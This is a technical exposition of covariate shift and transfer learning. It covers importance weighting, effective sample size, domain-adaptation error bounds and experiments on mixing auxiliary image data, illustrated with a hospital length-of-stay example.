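Nearest neighbours and time windows either use an example or ignore it. Importance weighting keeps all the auxiliary examples and counts each one according to how common its input is in the target distribution:

weight of an example with input x = target density at x / auxiliary density at x

Suppose 60% of our hospital's patients are over 65, compared with 20% of patients elsewhere. At every hospital, patients over 65 stay 8 days on average and younger ones stay 3. The average stay at our hospital is therefore 6 days, but a plain average of outside records gives 4. Importance weighting counts each older patient in the outside records 0.6/0.2 = 3 times and each younger one 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times, which brings the average to 6. The same weights work for fitting a model, because the weighted average loss on the outside records has the same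 expected value as the loss on our hospital's records.

The method needs target inputs but no target outputs, so the hospital could use it before any of its own patients had gone home. The hospital would usually have to estimate the ratio, and a common way is to train a classifier to tell target inputs from auxiliary ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability q of being from the target, that input's weight is q/(1 − q).

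Unequal weights increase the variance. If each output has noise with variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², where w now stands for the weight of one example. An unweighted average would have the same variance with this many examples:

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw²

*FOSSIL* (2025) traces this formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. The formula accounts only for variance. The broader meaning of effective sample size also includes bias, so the formula matches it only if the weights have removed all the bias. For 1,000 outside records in the example, the formula gives an effective sample size of 500.

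Whether weighting training data by relevance is worth the added variance depends on the model. Shimodaira showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) that in large samples, the ratio of test to training input density is the best weight if the model cannot represent the true relationship, and equal weights are best if it can. For moderate samples, the best choice is somewhere in between.

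The straight line and the quadratic fitted earlier to f(x) = x² show why. Let the m auxiliary inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the target inputs between 0 and 1. The weights are 2 below x = 1 and 0 above it, so weighting amounts to discarding half the data.

- For the straight line, weighting lowers the squared error due to bias from 0.089 to 0.006. It also roughly doubles the variance, from 2σ²/m to 4σ²/m. With σ = 1, weighting is worthwhile only if there are more than about 24 examples.
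- For the quadratic, which is unbiased anyway, weighting only raises the variance, from 3σ²/m to 6σ²/m.

### When a few examples carry most of the weight

With many input variables, the effective sample size can be much smaller than the actual one. In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) worked out a case with d independent, normally distributed inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1. If every input's mean differs by λ between the two sources, the effective sample size is the actual size multiplied by exp(−dλ²). For λ = 0.5, 50,000 auxiliary records are equivalent to about 39,000 with one input, 4,100 with ten and 340 with twenty.

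In their simulation, the output depended only on the first input. They trained decision trees on a million examples using the exact weights, and the error still grew as they added irrelevant inputs. The weights correct for every difference between the sources, including differences that don't affect the output. If the hospitals differ in how many patients have a surname beginning with M, weighting by surname adds variance without removing any bias.

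Maia Polo and Vicente therefore recommend first selecting the inputs that help predict the output, then calculating weights. They tested this on ten real datasets, adding irrelevant inputs to most of them and focusing on cases where the shift did the most damage. Selecting inputs and then weighting consistently gave lower errors than not weighting, and often much lower errors than using the exact weights for all the inputs.

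In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to summarise each example's inputs in a few numbers, then compute the example's weight from those numbers. Under certain conditions, the rate at which the error shrinks then depends on the length of the summary instead of the number of inputs. Across six datasets, this approach had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. However, the summary may omit something that affects the output. Two patients with the same summary could then have different expected lengths of stay at different hospitals, so a shift in the inputs would become a change in the relation between the summary and the output.

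Another remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives equal weights and a power of 1 gives full importance weighting. For the 1,000 outside records in the hospital example, the results are:

| Power | Weight of older patients | Weight of younger patients | Estimated stay (true value 6) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 832 |
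| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 500 |

Full weighting is clearly best here, because a bias of one or two days is far larger than the random error in an average of 500 patients. With small samples and mild shifts, full weighting can instead increase the error. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) used US birth records from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. They trained linear models on 50 to 200 births and repeated this 1,000 times. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, although the gap was only 0.003 squared kilograms at 50 births and had nearly vanished at 200. Capping the largest tenth of the weights hardly helped. Averaging the predictions of models fitted with different powers of the weights worked best.

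Some researchers choose the power by setting a minimum effective sample size. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026) weights a test set of quasars with detailed spectra to estimate how well several methods would work on quasars without them. Raising the weights to a power of about 0.36 kept the effective sample size at 30% of the test set. This rule limits the variance but not the remaining bias.

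### When the relation between input and output differs

Importance weighting assumes that the same input has the same expected output in both sources. If other hospitals keep every patient two days longer, the weighted average of their records is 8 days instead of 6. The effective sample size is still 500, so it does not reflect this bias.

Weighting can even increase the error. Suppose stays are four days longer elsewhere, but only for patients over 65. The plain average of outside records is then 4.8 days, which is 1.2 too low. The weighted average is 8.4, which is 2.4 too high, because it gives more weight to the patients whose stays differ.

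*Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling* (Hauptmann and Kramer, 2026) tests several correction methods when this assumption fails. Hauptmann and Kramer took eight datasets on subjects such as income, loans and diabetes, each with a yes-or-no outcome, and removed 90% of the positive cases from the training data. They also gave the correction methods a representative sample without outcomes. Removing the positive cases changes the relation between input and output as well as the mix of inputs. For example, a person with a 50% chance of a positive outcome in the original data has a 9% chance in the altered data.

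Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the two sets of inputs as similar as possible overall. Propensity weighting calculates them using a classifier that estimates which set each record came from. Maximum representative subsampling (MRS) instead drops the least representative records until a classifier can no longer tell the two sets apart, and gives the rest equal weight. Hauptmann and Kramer's two variants of MRS give less influence to the inputs that differ most.

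Hauptmann and Kramer trained classifiers on 50 different samples of each dataset. They defined bias as the share of test cases where the majority prediction is wrong, and variance as how often individual predictions differ from the majority. The averages below are calculated from their results for each dataset.

| Method | Bias, average of eight datasets | Variance, average of eight datasets | Bias, income data | Variance, income data |
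|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.245 | 0.080 | 0.292 | 0.134 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.244 | 0.111 | 0.252 | 0.256 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.243 | 0.090 | 0.288 | 0.217 |
| MRS | 0.241 | 0.071 | 0.278 | 0.133 |
| Feature-weighted MRS, random forest | 0.247 | 0.078 | 0.291 | 0.143 |
| Feature-weighted MRS, linear | 0.245 | 0.080 | 0.286 | 0.141 |
| Training on unaltered data | 0.171 | 0.056 | 0.208 | 0.052 |

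The expected trade-off is clearest in the income data, where kernel mean matching reduced bias the most but almost doubled the variance. On average, though, no method removed more than a small part of the extra bias. In four datasets, the bias was the same with and without correction, and close to the share of positive cases. This suggests that the majority prediction was negative for almost everyone, whatever the weights.

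Hauptmann and Kramer also measured how well the classifiers ranked positive cases above negative ones. Applying no correction gave the best average rank, followed by MRS, although the differences were small. Kernel mean matching came last even though it made the inputs most similar to the representative sample, so similar inputs are weak evidence that a correction has worked.

### When the auxiliary data leave cases out

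Importance weighting also requires the auxiliary data to cover every kind of input that occurs in the target distribution. If the other hospitals have no maternity wards, reweighting their records cannot make them represent women giving birth. In the earlier example with auxiliary inputs between 1 and 2 and target inputs between 0 and 1, every auxiliary example has a weight of zero.

Weighted estimates can also be unreliable when the outside data contain very few patients of a type we need. Suppose maternity patients make up 10% of our hospital's admissions but 0.1% of those elsewhere, so each outside maternity record gets a weight of 100. If 1,000 outside records include only one maternity patient, her record carries a tenth of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 92.

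There is a 37% chance that 1,000 outside records include no maternity patients. If so, all the weights are equal and the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000. This is the highest possible value, even though maternity patients are missing, because the formula only counts the examples that are present. The hospital would do better to check each new patient's distance from the nearest training example, which is large when similar cases are missing.

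## Error bounds for training on mixed data

The exact formulas for averages and for the one-input discriminant hold only when the data take a particular form, such as normal distributions with a fixed shift. A hospital that trains a decision tree on ten variables has no such formula. Learning theory instead provides an error bound, an upper limit on the target error that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, for any pair of target and auxiliary distributions. Because the bound must hold even in the worst case, it is usually far above the hospital's actual error.

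Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound for mixed data, extending an earlier one from *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. It covers predictors that answer yes or no, for example to whether a patient will stay longer than a week. From a class of such predictors, the learner picks the one with the lowest value of:

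α × (error rate on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error rate on auxiliary examples)

Setting α = 1 uses only the target data and α = 0 only the auxiliary data. Pooling corresponds to α = n/(n + m).

### The three parts of the bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, the target error of the chosen predictor is at most:

best target error + 4√V · √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) + 2(1 − α)D

- The first part is the lowest target error that any predictor in the class can achieve. No choice of training data can reduce it.
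- The second part limits the effect of chance. V equals 2d·log(2(n + m + 1)) + 2·log(8/δ), where d is the VC dimension of the class, so it grows with capacity. The expression under the second square root is 1 divided by Kish's effective sample size for the weighted examples, and it is smallest under pooling.
- The third part limits the effect of the shift. D measures how far the two distributions differ, and 1 − α is the share of the weight on the auxiliary data.

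The third part has a factor of 2 because the weighted error can understate the chosen predictor's target error by up to (1 − α)D and overstate the best predictor's target error by up to the same amount.

### How the bound measures the shift

D is the sum of two quantities. The first reflects differences in the inputs and is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence, where H is the class of predictors. This half is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in H, between how often the two disagree on target inputs and how often they disagree on auxiliary inputs.

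Suppose the class consists of rules that predict a long stay for every patient above a certain age. Rules with cut-offs of 60 and 70 disagree only about patients between those ages, so the half-divergence is the largest difference between the hospitals in the share of patients within any one age range. In the earlier example, 60% of our hospital's patients were over 65, compared with 20% elsewhere, so the half-divergence is at least 0.4. A difference in surnames would not affect it, because no rule in this class uses them.

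The second quantity, λ, is the lowest sum of target error and auxiliary error that a single predictor in the class can achieve. If a rule based on age is wrong about 4% of our patients and 6% of patients elsewhere, λ is at most 0.1. If similar patients stay long at our hospital but leave early elsewhere, every rule has a high error in at least one place, so λ is large.

Together, the two quantities limit the target error of any predictor h. Let g be the predictor that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a target patient, either g is wrong too or h and g disagree. The half-divergence limits how much more often they disagree about target patients than about auxiliary ones. They can disagree about an auxiliary patient only if one of them is wrong. Adding these up shows that the target error of h is at most its auxiliary error plus D.

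The hospital can estimate the divergence without knowing any outcomes by training a classifier to tell its own patients from others. A classifier that assigns everyone over 65 to the hospital is wrong about 40% of the hospital's patients and 20% of the others. One minus the sum of these error rates is again 0.4. Ben-David and colleagues used this method in their experiments, although it gives only a lower bound on the divergence in their theorem.

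Estimating λ requires target outcomes, so it is difficult for the same reason that estimating Δ was for the averages. Other measures of shift have much the same problem. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists bounds based on about a dozen measures, and most of these bounds contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

### The best weight

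To find the α that minimises the bound, write it as n/(n + m) + t, where t is the extra weight on the target data compared with pooling. The expression under the second square root becomes 1/(n + m) + t²(n + m)/(nm), and the shift term falls by 2D per unit of t. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for t gives the formula that De Silva and colleagues use:

α = n/(n + m) · (1 + m/√(4ρ²(n + m) − nm))

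Here ρ = √V/D, roughly the capacity of the class relative to the shift. The formula applies when n is below 4ρ².

With ρ = 10, n = 100 and m = 1,000, the best α is about 0.25, compared with 0.09 under pooling. Each target example then counts about 3.3 times as much as an auxiliary one. For the age rules and a 95% guarantee, ρ is about 10 if D is 0.5 (for example, with a half-divergence of 0.4 and a λ of 0.1). The table shows the second and third parts of the bound for that case.

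| α | Kish's effective sample size | Sampling term | Shift term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (auxiliary data only) | 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| 0.09 (pooling) | 1,100 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.51 |
| 0.25 (the best value) | 850 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 364 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 1 (target data only) | 100 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

All the sums are above 1, the highest possible error rate, so at these sample sizes the bound guarantees nothing, even for a class as simple as age cut-offs. At most, it is useful for comparing different weights.

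If the hospital collects more of its own records, the best α rises to 0.48 at n = 200, 0.72 at n = 300, and 1 at n = 4ρ² = 400. With 400 or more of its own records, the bound is lowest when the hospital uses no auxiliary data, however much is available.

When all the weight is on the target data and a small weight w is moved to the auxiliary data, the sampling term falls by about 4√V·w/√n and the shift term rises by 2Dw. Both changes are proportional to w, so the auxiliary data help only if 2√V/√n is greater than D, which gives the threshold n < 4ρ². This threshold does not depend on the number of auxiliary examples. Ben-David and colleagues describe a second threshold, below which an auxiliary sample is too small to be worth using, but their formula does not produce one.

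The weighted average has no such threshold. Moving a small weight w to the auxiliary average reduces the variance by about 2wσ²/n and adds a squared bias of only w²Δ², so a small enough w always lowers the total error.

The bound cannot use the squared shift because it also has to cover classes in which the error changes in jumps. Suppose a class contains only rule A, which misclassifies 20% of target patients and 30% of auxiliary patients, and rule B, which misclassifies 25% and 20%. With plenty of data, the learner picks B, the worse rule for target patients, whenever α is below two-thirds. In general, the loss from picking the wrong rule can be as large as (1 − α)/α times the difference between the rules' auxiliary errors. When α is close to 1, halving the weight on the auxiliary data halves this worst-case loss, whereas it would divide the squared bias by four when estimating an average.

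When auxiliary data are unlimited, the shift term also means that the bound is minimised by using only one source. The best α is 0 if n is below 4ρ² and 1 if it is above, whereas the exact formula for averages always mixes the two sources. Dropping the auxiliary data adds little error when n is large, though, because they reduce error only as much as a limited number of extra target records would.

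### Comparing the bound with the true error

De Silva and colleagues compared the bound with the exact error of their discriminant classifier, trained on pooled data. The values below follow from their formulas with n = 100, a shift of 1.6 and a 95% guarantee.

| Auxiliary examples | True error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.94% | 255% |
| 24 | 30.93% | 261% |
| 100 | 30.95% | 264% |
| 1,000 | 31.05% | 231% |
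| Unlimited | 31.08% | 166% |

The bound is never below 100%, so it is vacuous. It also rises over the first few dozen auxiliary examples, where the true error dips, and later falls while the true error climbs.

The bound would not show the dip in error at intermediate amounts of auxiliary data even if its constants were much smaller. Let f be the auxiliary share of the pooled data. Apart from a slowly growing logarithm, the shift term is proportional to f and the sampling term to √(1 − f). Their sum is concave in f, so the bound is always lowest with either no auxiliary data or an unlimited amount. The exact error of a pooled average, f²Δ² + (1 − f)σ²/n, is convex in f and can have a minimum in between.

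Another weakness is that λ counts noise as shift. In the discriminant example, every cut-off misclassifies at least about 31% of the cases in each distribution, so λ is about 0.62, and it would be the same if the two distributions were identical. With unlimited auxiliary data drawn from the target distribution itself, the error bound would then be 154%, even though training on those data would give the best possible cut-off.

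De Silva and colleagues found better agreement in shape when the shift was large. In their experiments with image classifiers, the best α was close to 1. Their search left out α = 1, so these experiments do not test the threshold.

Ben-David and colleagues tested a simplified version of the bound on Amazon product reviews. They trained linear classifiers on the counts of 1,600 common words and word pairs to judge whether clothing reviews were favourable, using reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware as auxiliary data. They assumed λ was negligible, since words of praise are much the same for all products, and estimated the divergence by training a classifier to tell the product types apart.

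The bound was again far too high to estimate the error, but the α that minimised it gave low test error in each case shown. Product types with a larger estimated divergence led to higher error, and the best α rose with the number of clothing reviews. For a typical divergence in these data, the threshold was about 3,130 target reviews.

Someone choosing data can therefore use the bound to compare possible sources and to judge whether to weight the target data more or less when the sample size changes. To find out whether adding 5,000 particular records will reduce the error, they would have to train with and without those records and compare the results on target examples.

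### Several auxiliary sources

When the auxiliary data come from several hospitals, each hospital can have its own weight α_j. The sampling term then contains the sum of α_j²/m_j, where m_j is the number of records from hospital j. Ben-David and colleagues give two versions of the shift term. One compares each source with the target and averages the results, while the other compares the target with the weighted mixture of the sources.

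The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose 60% of our hospital's patients are over 65, one outside hospital treats only people over 65, another treats only younger people, and patients within each age group are alike everywhere. For the age rules, the half-divergence from our hospital is 0.4 for the first outside hospital and 0.6 for the second. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the average half-divergence is 0.48, but the mixture's divergence is zero because it has the same proportions of older and younger patients as our hospital.

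Matching the target in this way can reduce the effective sample size. If the first hospital supplies 200 records and the second 1,800, these weights make the 2,000 records equivalent to about 530 equally weighted ones. The mixture version also requires a single predictor that works well for both the target and the mixture, whereas the version that compares sources one at a time allows a different predictor for each comparison.

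In both versions the analyst has to know which sources are close to the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, proved that the analyst may be unable to learn this from the data, even when every source has the same best classifier as the target. An analyst who knew how the distributions were related could reduce the error by adding more sources, even if each source stayed small. Without that knowledge, no method can guarantee that the error keeps falling as the number of sources grows, unless the outcomes contain little noise, in which case simple pooling is close to optimal.

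A ranking of the sources by their closeness to the target is enough to overcome most of this difficulty. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that uses such a ranking to choose a near-optimal combination of sources, which may leave out some that share the target's best classifier. Analysts often have an approximate ranking, for example when the distribution drifts slowly and more recent data better resemble the present distribution.

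### Sharper bounds on what auxiliary data are worth

Auxiliary data can be useful even when their divergence from the target data is large. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, give an example with one input variable and no noise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, auxiliary inputs between 0 and 2, and the correct answer changes from no to yes at 0.5. The auxiliary data reveal this cut-off, and half of them fall between 0 and 1, so two auxiliary examples are about as useful as one target example. Yet the standard divergences are at least 0.25, which wrongly suggests that a classifier trained on auxiliary data could misclassify about a quarter of target cases no matter how many examples it had.

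Their alternative measure compares excess errors, meaning the amounts by which a predictor's errors exceed the lowest achievable ones. The transfer exponent is the smallest number r for which every predictor in the class satisfies:

excess target error ≤ C × (excess auxiliary error)^(1/r)

where C is a constant. If both sources are equally noisy, m auxiliary examples are worth about m^(1/r) target examples, ignoring constant factors. With r = 1 their value grows in proportion to m, but with r = 2, 10,000 auxiliary examples are worth only about 100 target ones. The exponent can also be below 1, in which case auxiliary examples are worth more than target ones. This happens if they are concentrated near the cut-off, where they give the most information about its position.

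Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that a learner could achieve the best possible error, up to constant factors, using only the more informative of the two datasets. For the weighted average, the constant is at most two, because the best weighting of the target and auxiliary averages can at most halve the smaller of their squared errors.

They also describe how to choose which data to buy when target and auxiliary examples have different prices. The learner spends equal amounts on both, doubles the spending each round, and stops once either dataset is large enough to guarantee the required error. The total cost is close to the cost of buying only the better-value data, even though the learner does not know in advance which that is. The guarantee requires a large set of target inputs without outcomes and assumes that one predictor is best for both distributions.

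In *Help Me Help You* (2024, revised in October 2026), Hanneke and Kpotufe identify when combining two datasets can achieve much more than the better one alone. For example, one classifier might recognise animals in photographs by their shape, another by their texture and a third by the background. In the auxiliary photographs every animal is in its usual habitat, so shape and background work equally well and texture does worse. In the target photographs the animals can be anywhere, so background fails, while texture is almost as good as shape. A small target sample is enough to rule out background and a large auxiliary sample rules out texture, but neither rules out both, so both samples are needed to identify shape as the best.

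Such gains are impossible in problems like linear regression, where both the loss and the class of predictors are convex. A loss is convex if the average of two predictions never has a higher loss than the average of their losses, and a class is convex if it contains every average of its members. In these problems, combining datasets can reduce the error only by a constant factor, as it does for the weighted average. In practice, a few target examples can be especially valuable if the auxiliary data contain misleading shortcuts, such as the background of a photograph.

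Training one classifier on each dataset and picking the better one using held-out target examples can miss the best classifier. In the photograph example, the auxiliary data might produce the background classifier and the target data the texture classifier, neither of which is the best one. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead choose from all the predictors that neither dataset rules out. If none remains, they choose the predictor with the lowest auxiliary error among those that the target data support. Up to constant factors, the guaranteed error is never worse than with target data alone. The method is efficient to compute for linear regression, but it is still mainly theoretical for most other models.

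These guarantees assume that the class of predictors is fixed in advance. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) shows that when the learner must also choose the class, for example by deciding how flexible the model should be, in some cases no method can match the error achievable with knowledge of the distributions, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

### Distributions outside the mix

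Developers sometimes train a predictor on data from many sources, hoping it will also work on a new population. This is safe if the new population is a mixture of the old ones. A predictor that is wrong about at most 10% of patients at each of twenty hospitals is wrong about at most 10% of patients in any mixture of those hospitals' populations, whatever the proportions.

There is no general guarantee outside such mixtures. Suppose none of the twenty hospitals treats anyone over 65, but 60% of patients at a new hospital are that old. In one case, all of these older patients stay longer than a week, and in another, none do. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner produces the same predictor. In at least one case, that predictor is wrong for at least half of the older patients, and so for at least 30% of the new hospital's patients. Adding more hospitals without older patients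 would not change this.

Inputs from the new population help reveal gaps like this one but may not be enough. Hanneke and Kpotufe cite a 2010 proof that auxiliary data can be useless without target outcomes, even if the best classifiers for the two distributions are almost identical. In the hospital example, even a few older patients with known lengths of stay would show which of the two possibilities was true.

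## Controlled experiments with image classifiers

With photographs, an experimenter can control how much the auxiliary data differ from the target data, for example by rotating every auxiliary image by 10° for a small shift or 90° for a large one. Two hospitals differ in many ways at once, and nobody can adjust the difference. Public image collections are also big enough to vary n and m freely, repeat each experiment with fresh samples, and keep thousands of labelled target images for testing.

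Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as birds, cats and trucks. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels.

### Measuring bias and variance in a network

Neural networks have no exact formula for bias and variance, but we can estimate both by training copies of a network on separate samples. Variance is the amount the copies disagree about a photograph, and bias is the error they share.

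Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, split the CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves of 25,000 and trained one copy of a neural network on each. For each test image, a copy outputs ten probabilities, one per class. Half the squared distance between the two copies' outputs estimates the variance. Subtracting this from their average squared error gives an estimate of the squared bias.

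Suppose a photograph shows a cat. One copy of the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the other assigns each 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The squared distance between the outputs is 0.32. Half of that, 0.16, is the estimated variance, and the remaining 0.10 of the average error is the estimated squared bias. An estimate from one image is rough, so Yang and colleagues averaged over the test images and three random splits. Their estimates are for a network trained on half the available data, and the bias includes any noise in the labels.

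They used ResNet34, a 34-layer network, and varied its width (the number of filters in each layer) from an eighth of the usual number to four times that number. As width increased, variance rose and then fell, whereas Geman and colleagues had expected it to keep rising with network size. Bias fell almost throughout and was larger than variance, so wider networks had lower total error. Other networks and datasets showed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced some training labels with random ones, the variance peak became high enough that total error fell, rose and fell again as width increased, which is called double descent.

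A simplified network helps explain the peak. It has d inputs, a fixed random first layer of p units, and a trained second layer. With unlimited data and almost no penalty on large weights, the network captures a randomly chosen share γ = p/d of the directions in which the inputs vary. If the correct outputs have a variance of 1, the squared bias is (1 − γ)² and the variance is γ(1 − γ). At γ = 0.25 these are 0.56 and 0.19, at 0.5 they are both 0.25, and at 1 both are zero. Since the data are unlimited, all of this variance comes from the random first layer, and more training data would not reduce it.

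Yang and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather. Here the clean training photographs are the auxiliary data and the corrupted ones are the target. Bias and variance were both higher on the corrupted photographs, but bias accounted for most of the extra error. Averaging the predictions of many such networks would therefore remove only a small part of that extra error. Deeper networks had lower bias on the corrupted photographs and slightly higher variance.

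### Adding shifted images to a small target set

Yang and colleagues trained on one distribution and tested on another. De Silva and colleagues mixed the two in training, which is closer to the hospital's problem. They fixed a small set of target images, added growing numbers of auxiliary images, and gave every image equal weight. They repeated most experiments ten times with different random samples. Their smallest network had 120,000 parameters, and the other two were small versions of the wide residual network, a common design for image classification.

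| Target images | Auxiliary images | Target examples (n) | Target error as auxiliary images increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright birds and cats (CIFAR-10) | Rotated birds and cats | 100 | Fell steadily for small angles; fell, then rose for large ones |
| Sharp frogs and horses (CIFAR-10) | Blurred frogs and horses | 100 | Fell steadily for slight blur; fell, then rose for strong blur |
| Upright handwritten digits (MNIST) | Rotated digits | 100 | Fell, then rose for large angles |
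| Photographs of dogs, elephants and horses (PACS) | Sketches of the same animals | 30 | Fell, then rose |
| Photographs of birds and planes (DomainNet) | Pictures in other styles | 50 | Fell, then rose for some styles |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ten classes | ImageNet photographs of the same classes | 100 | Fell throughout |

In the rotation experiments, De Silva and colleagues left out rotated versions of the chosen target images, so the auxiliary images showed other birds and cats. With rotations of 60° and 135°, the error was higher with 2,000 rotated images than with a smaller number. For the smallest network, adding 5,000 images rotated by 135° gave a higher error than adding none.

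The last row is a counterexample, because each added batch of ImageNet photographs lowered the error, though by less than the same number of CIFAR-10 photographs would have. ImageNet is a much larger collection, and its pictures differ from CIFAR-10's even after they are shrunk to the same size. The error of the pooled average also falls with every added example if the shift is below σ/√(2n). That threshold is high when n is only 100 but drops as n grows, so the same ImageNet pictures could still raise the error of a classifier that already had 50,000 target photographs.

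De Silva and colleagues also tried auxiliary images of entirely different things. They divided CIFAR-10 into five two-class problems and tested all 20 ordered pairs, with one problem as the target and another as the auxiliary data. In one pair, the network had to tell birds from cats, while the auxiliary images showed ships and trucks under the same two labels. Even here, a few auxiliary images reduced the error, but adding more increased it. The network may have learned edges and textures that are useful for any photograph, although the experiment does not test this.

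The dip weakened or vanished as the target set grew, both for rotated digits and for a harder DomainNet problem with 40 kinds of animal. The exact formula for De Silva and colleagues' discriminant classifier has the same property. However, they calculated bias and variance separately only for the discriminant and measured only the error rate of their networks, so the explanation for the networks is inferred from the resemblance between the curves. Training several copies of a network at each amount of auxiliary data, as Yang and colleagues did with clean data, would test that explanation directly.

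Each of these experiments used one auxiliary source at a time. *RADAR* (2026) instead considers which of several image styles to add to a target set, and uses the usual term "negative transfer" for cases where the additions lower accuracy. Each source can be included or left out, so k sources allow 2^k combinations. DomainNet has five styles besides photographs, so comparing every combination takes 32 training runs, and more if the number of images is varied or runs are repeated.

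### Removing the harm

For the birds and cats with ships and trucks, De Silva and colleagues tried three standard remedies that do not require knowing which images are auxiliary:

- Augmentation, which alters the training images by random cropping and flipping, lowered the error at every amount of auxiliary data, but the error still rose as ships and trucks were added.
- Pretraining the network on 14,000 ImageNet photographs of birds and cats also lowered the error. When the researchers then continued training on the mixed set, more ships and trucks still made it worse.
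- Choosing the training settings separately for each amount of auxiliary data did not prevent the rise, even though the researchers made the choice using a validation set that contained only target images.

Weighting the two sources did stop the error from rising as auxiliary images were added. De Silva and colleagues minimised the α-weighted sum from the error bound, replacing each source's error rate with its average loss, and searched for the best α at each m. Giving each source half the weight was enough for the PACS photographs, but for the CIFAR-10 pairs it was enough only with augmentation.

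It was unclear whether weighting would work for neural networks because, as Byrd and Lipton pointed out in 2019, a large network can fit every training example perfectly. Both losses are then zero, and so is their weighted sum for any α. De Silva and colleagues suggest that α still matters because the cross-entropy loss gets close to zero without reaching it.

The make-up of each training batch, the small set of images a network learns from at one time, also mattered. With 30 target photographs and 600 sketches, a random batch of 16 contains no photographs about 45% of the time. The researchers got lower errors when they filled half or three-quarters of every batch with target images.

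This remedy requires the analyst to know which examples are auxiliary and to hold out target examples for choosing α. A hospital can usually identify auxiliary examples because records include the name of the hospital they came from, but images collected from the web often have no such label. Holding out enough target examples is hard when target data are scarce. With 100 held-out images and an error rate near 30%, the measured error has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Comparing different values of α on the same images removes some of this noise, but small differences would still be hard to detect.

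Jain and colleagues offer a way to choose the weight with fewer training runs. They train on each source alone at several sample sizes, then predict the error of any mixture. Let w = 1 − α be the weight on the auxiliary data. Let T be the excess error from n target examples alone, B the excess error that would remain with unlimited auxiliary data alone, and A the additional error from having only m auxiliary examples. The prediction is:

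excess error ≈ w²B + (w²A^(1/β) + (1 − w)²T^(1/β))^β

The exponent β describes how fast the error falls as target data increase. When β = 1, the formula is the same as the one for the weighted average. For neural networks, β is usually less than 1.

Jain and colleagues tested the formula with CIFAR-10 as the target and CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with it, as auxiliary data. For their nine-layer network, the fitted values were β = 0.40 and B = 0.20, so no amount of CIFAR-100 data alone would bring the error much below 20%. If each source alone gives an error of 30%, the formula predicts an error of 22% for the best mixture, with a weight of about 0.6 on the auxiliary data. The measured errors, averaged over ten runs, followed the predicted curves well.

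However, the experiment probably overstates the value of unrelated images. CIFAR-100 images have no CIFAR-10 labels, so Jain and colleagues labelled them with a second network they had trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When n is below 10,000, those labels carry information from more CIFAR-10 images than the n in the training set.

### Augmented images as auxiliary data

Augmentation adds auxiliary data, since a flipped or recoloured photograph keeps its label but comes from a somewhat different distribution. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured how many extra real images augmentation is worth. They trained networks with and without augmentation on samples of different sizes from CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures, and fitted a curve of accuracy against sample size for each. The horizontal gap between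 the curves is the number of extra real images that a network trained without augmentation would need to reach the same accuracy. This equals the effective sample size minus the number of real images used with augmentation.

TrivialAug alters training images with flips, crops and a random choice from 14 changes of colour and geometry. With 50,000 real images, it helped about as much as adding 100,000 more. As the number of real images grew, its benefit declined faster than that of simple horizontal flips, which remained useful up to about 350,000 real images, a figure extrapolated beyond the data. TrivialAug produces more varied pictures than horizontal flips do, but they look less like real photographs.

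Geiping and colleagues separated the two effects by creating a fixed set of altered images before training. When they replaced each photograph with one TrivialAug version, accuracy fell because the network had the same number of images, but from a less relevant distribution. With two or four different versions of each photograph, the added variety outweighed the harm from the shift.

The value of augmentation also depended on the target data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the stronger augmentations helped more than any number of additional clean images. Augmented images match clean photographs poorly, but they cover some of the ways corrupted photographs differ from clean ones.

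Augmented images can help even when they could never occur in the target distribution. Geiping and colleagues took one photograph from each CIFAR-10 class and built a classification task in which every training and test image was a rotation of one of these photographs. Adding flipped or cropped versions to the training data reduced the test error, and crops reduced it greatly, even though no rotation produces a mirror image or a crop.

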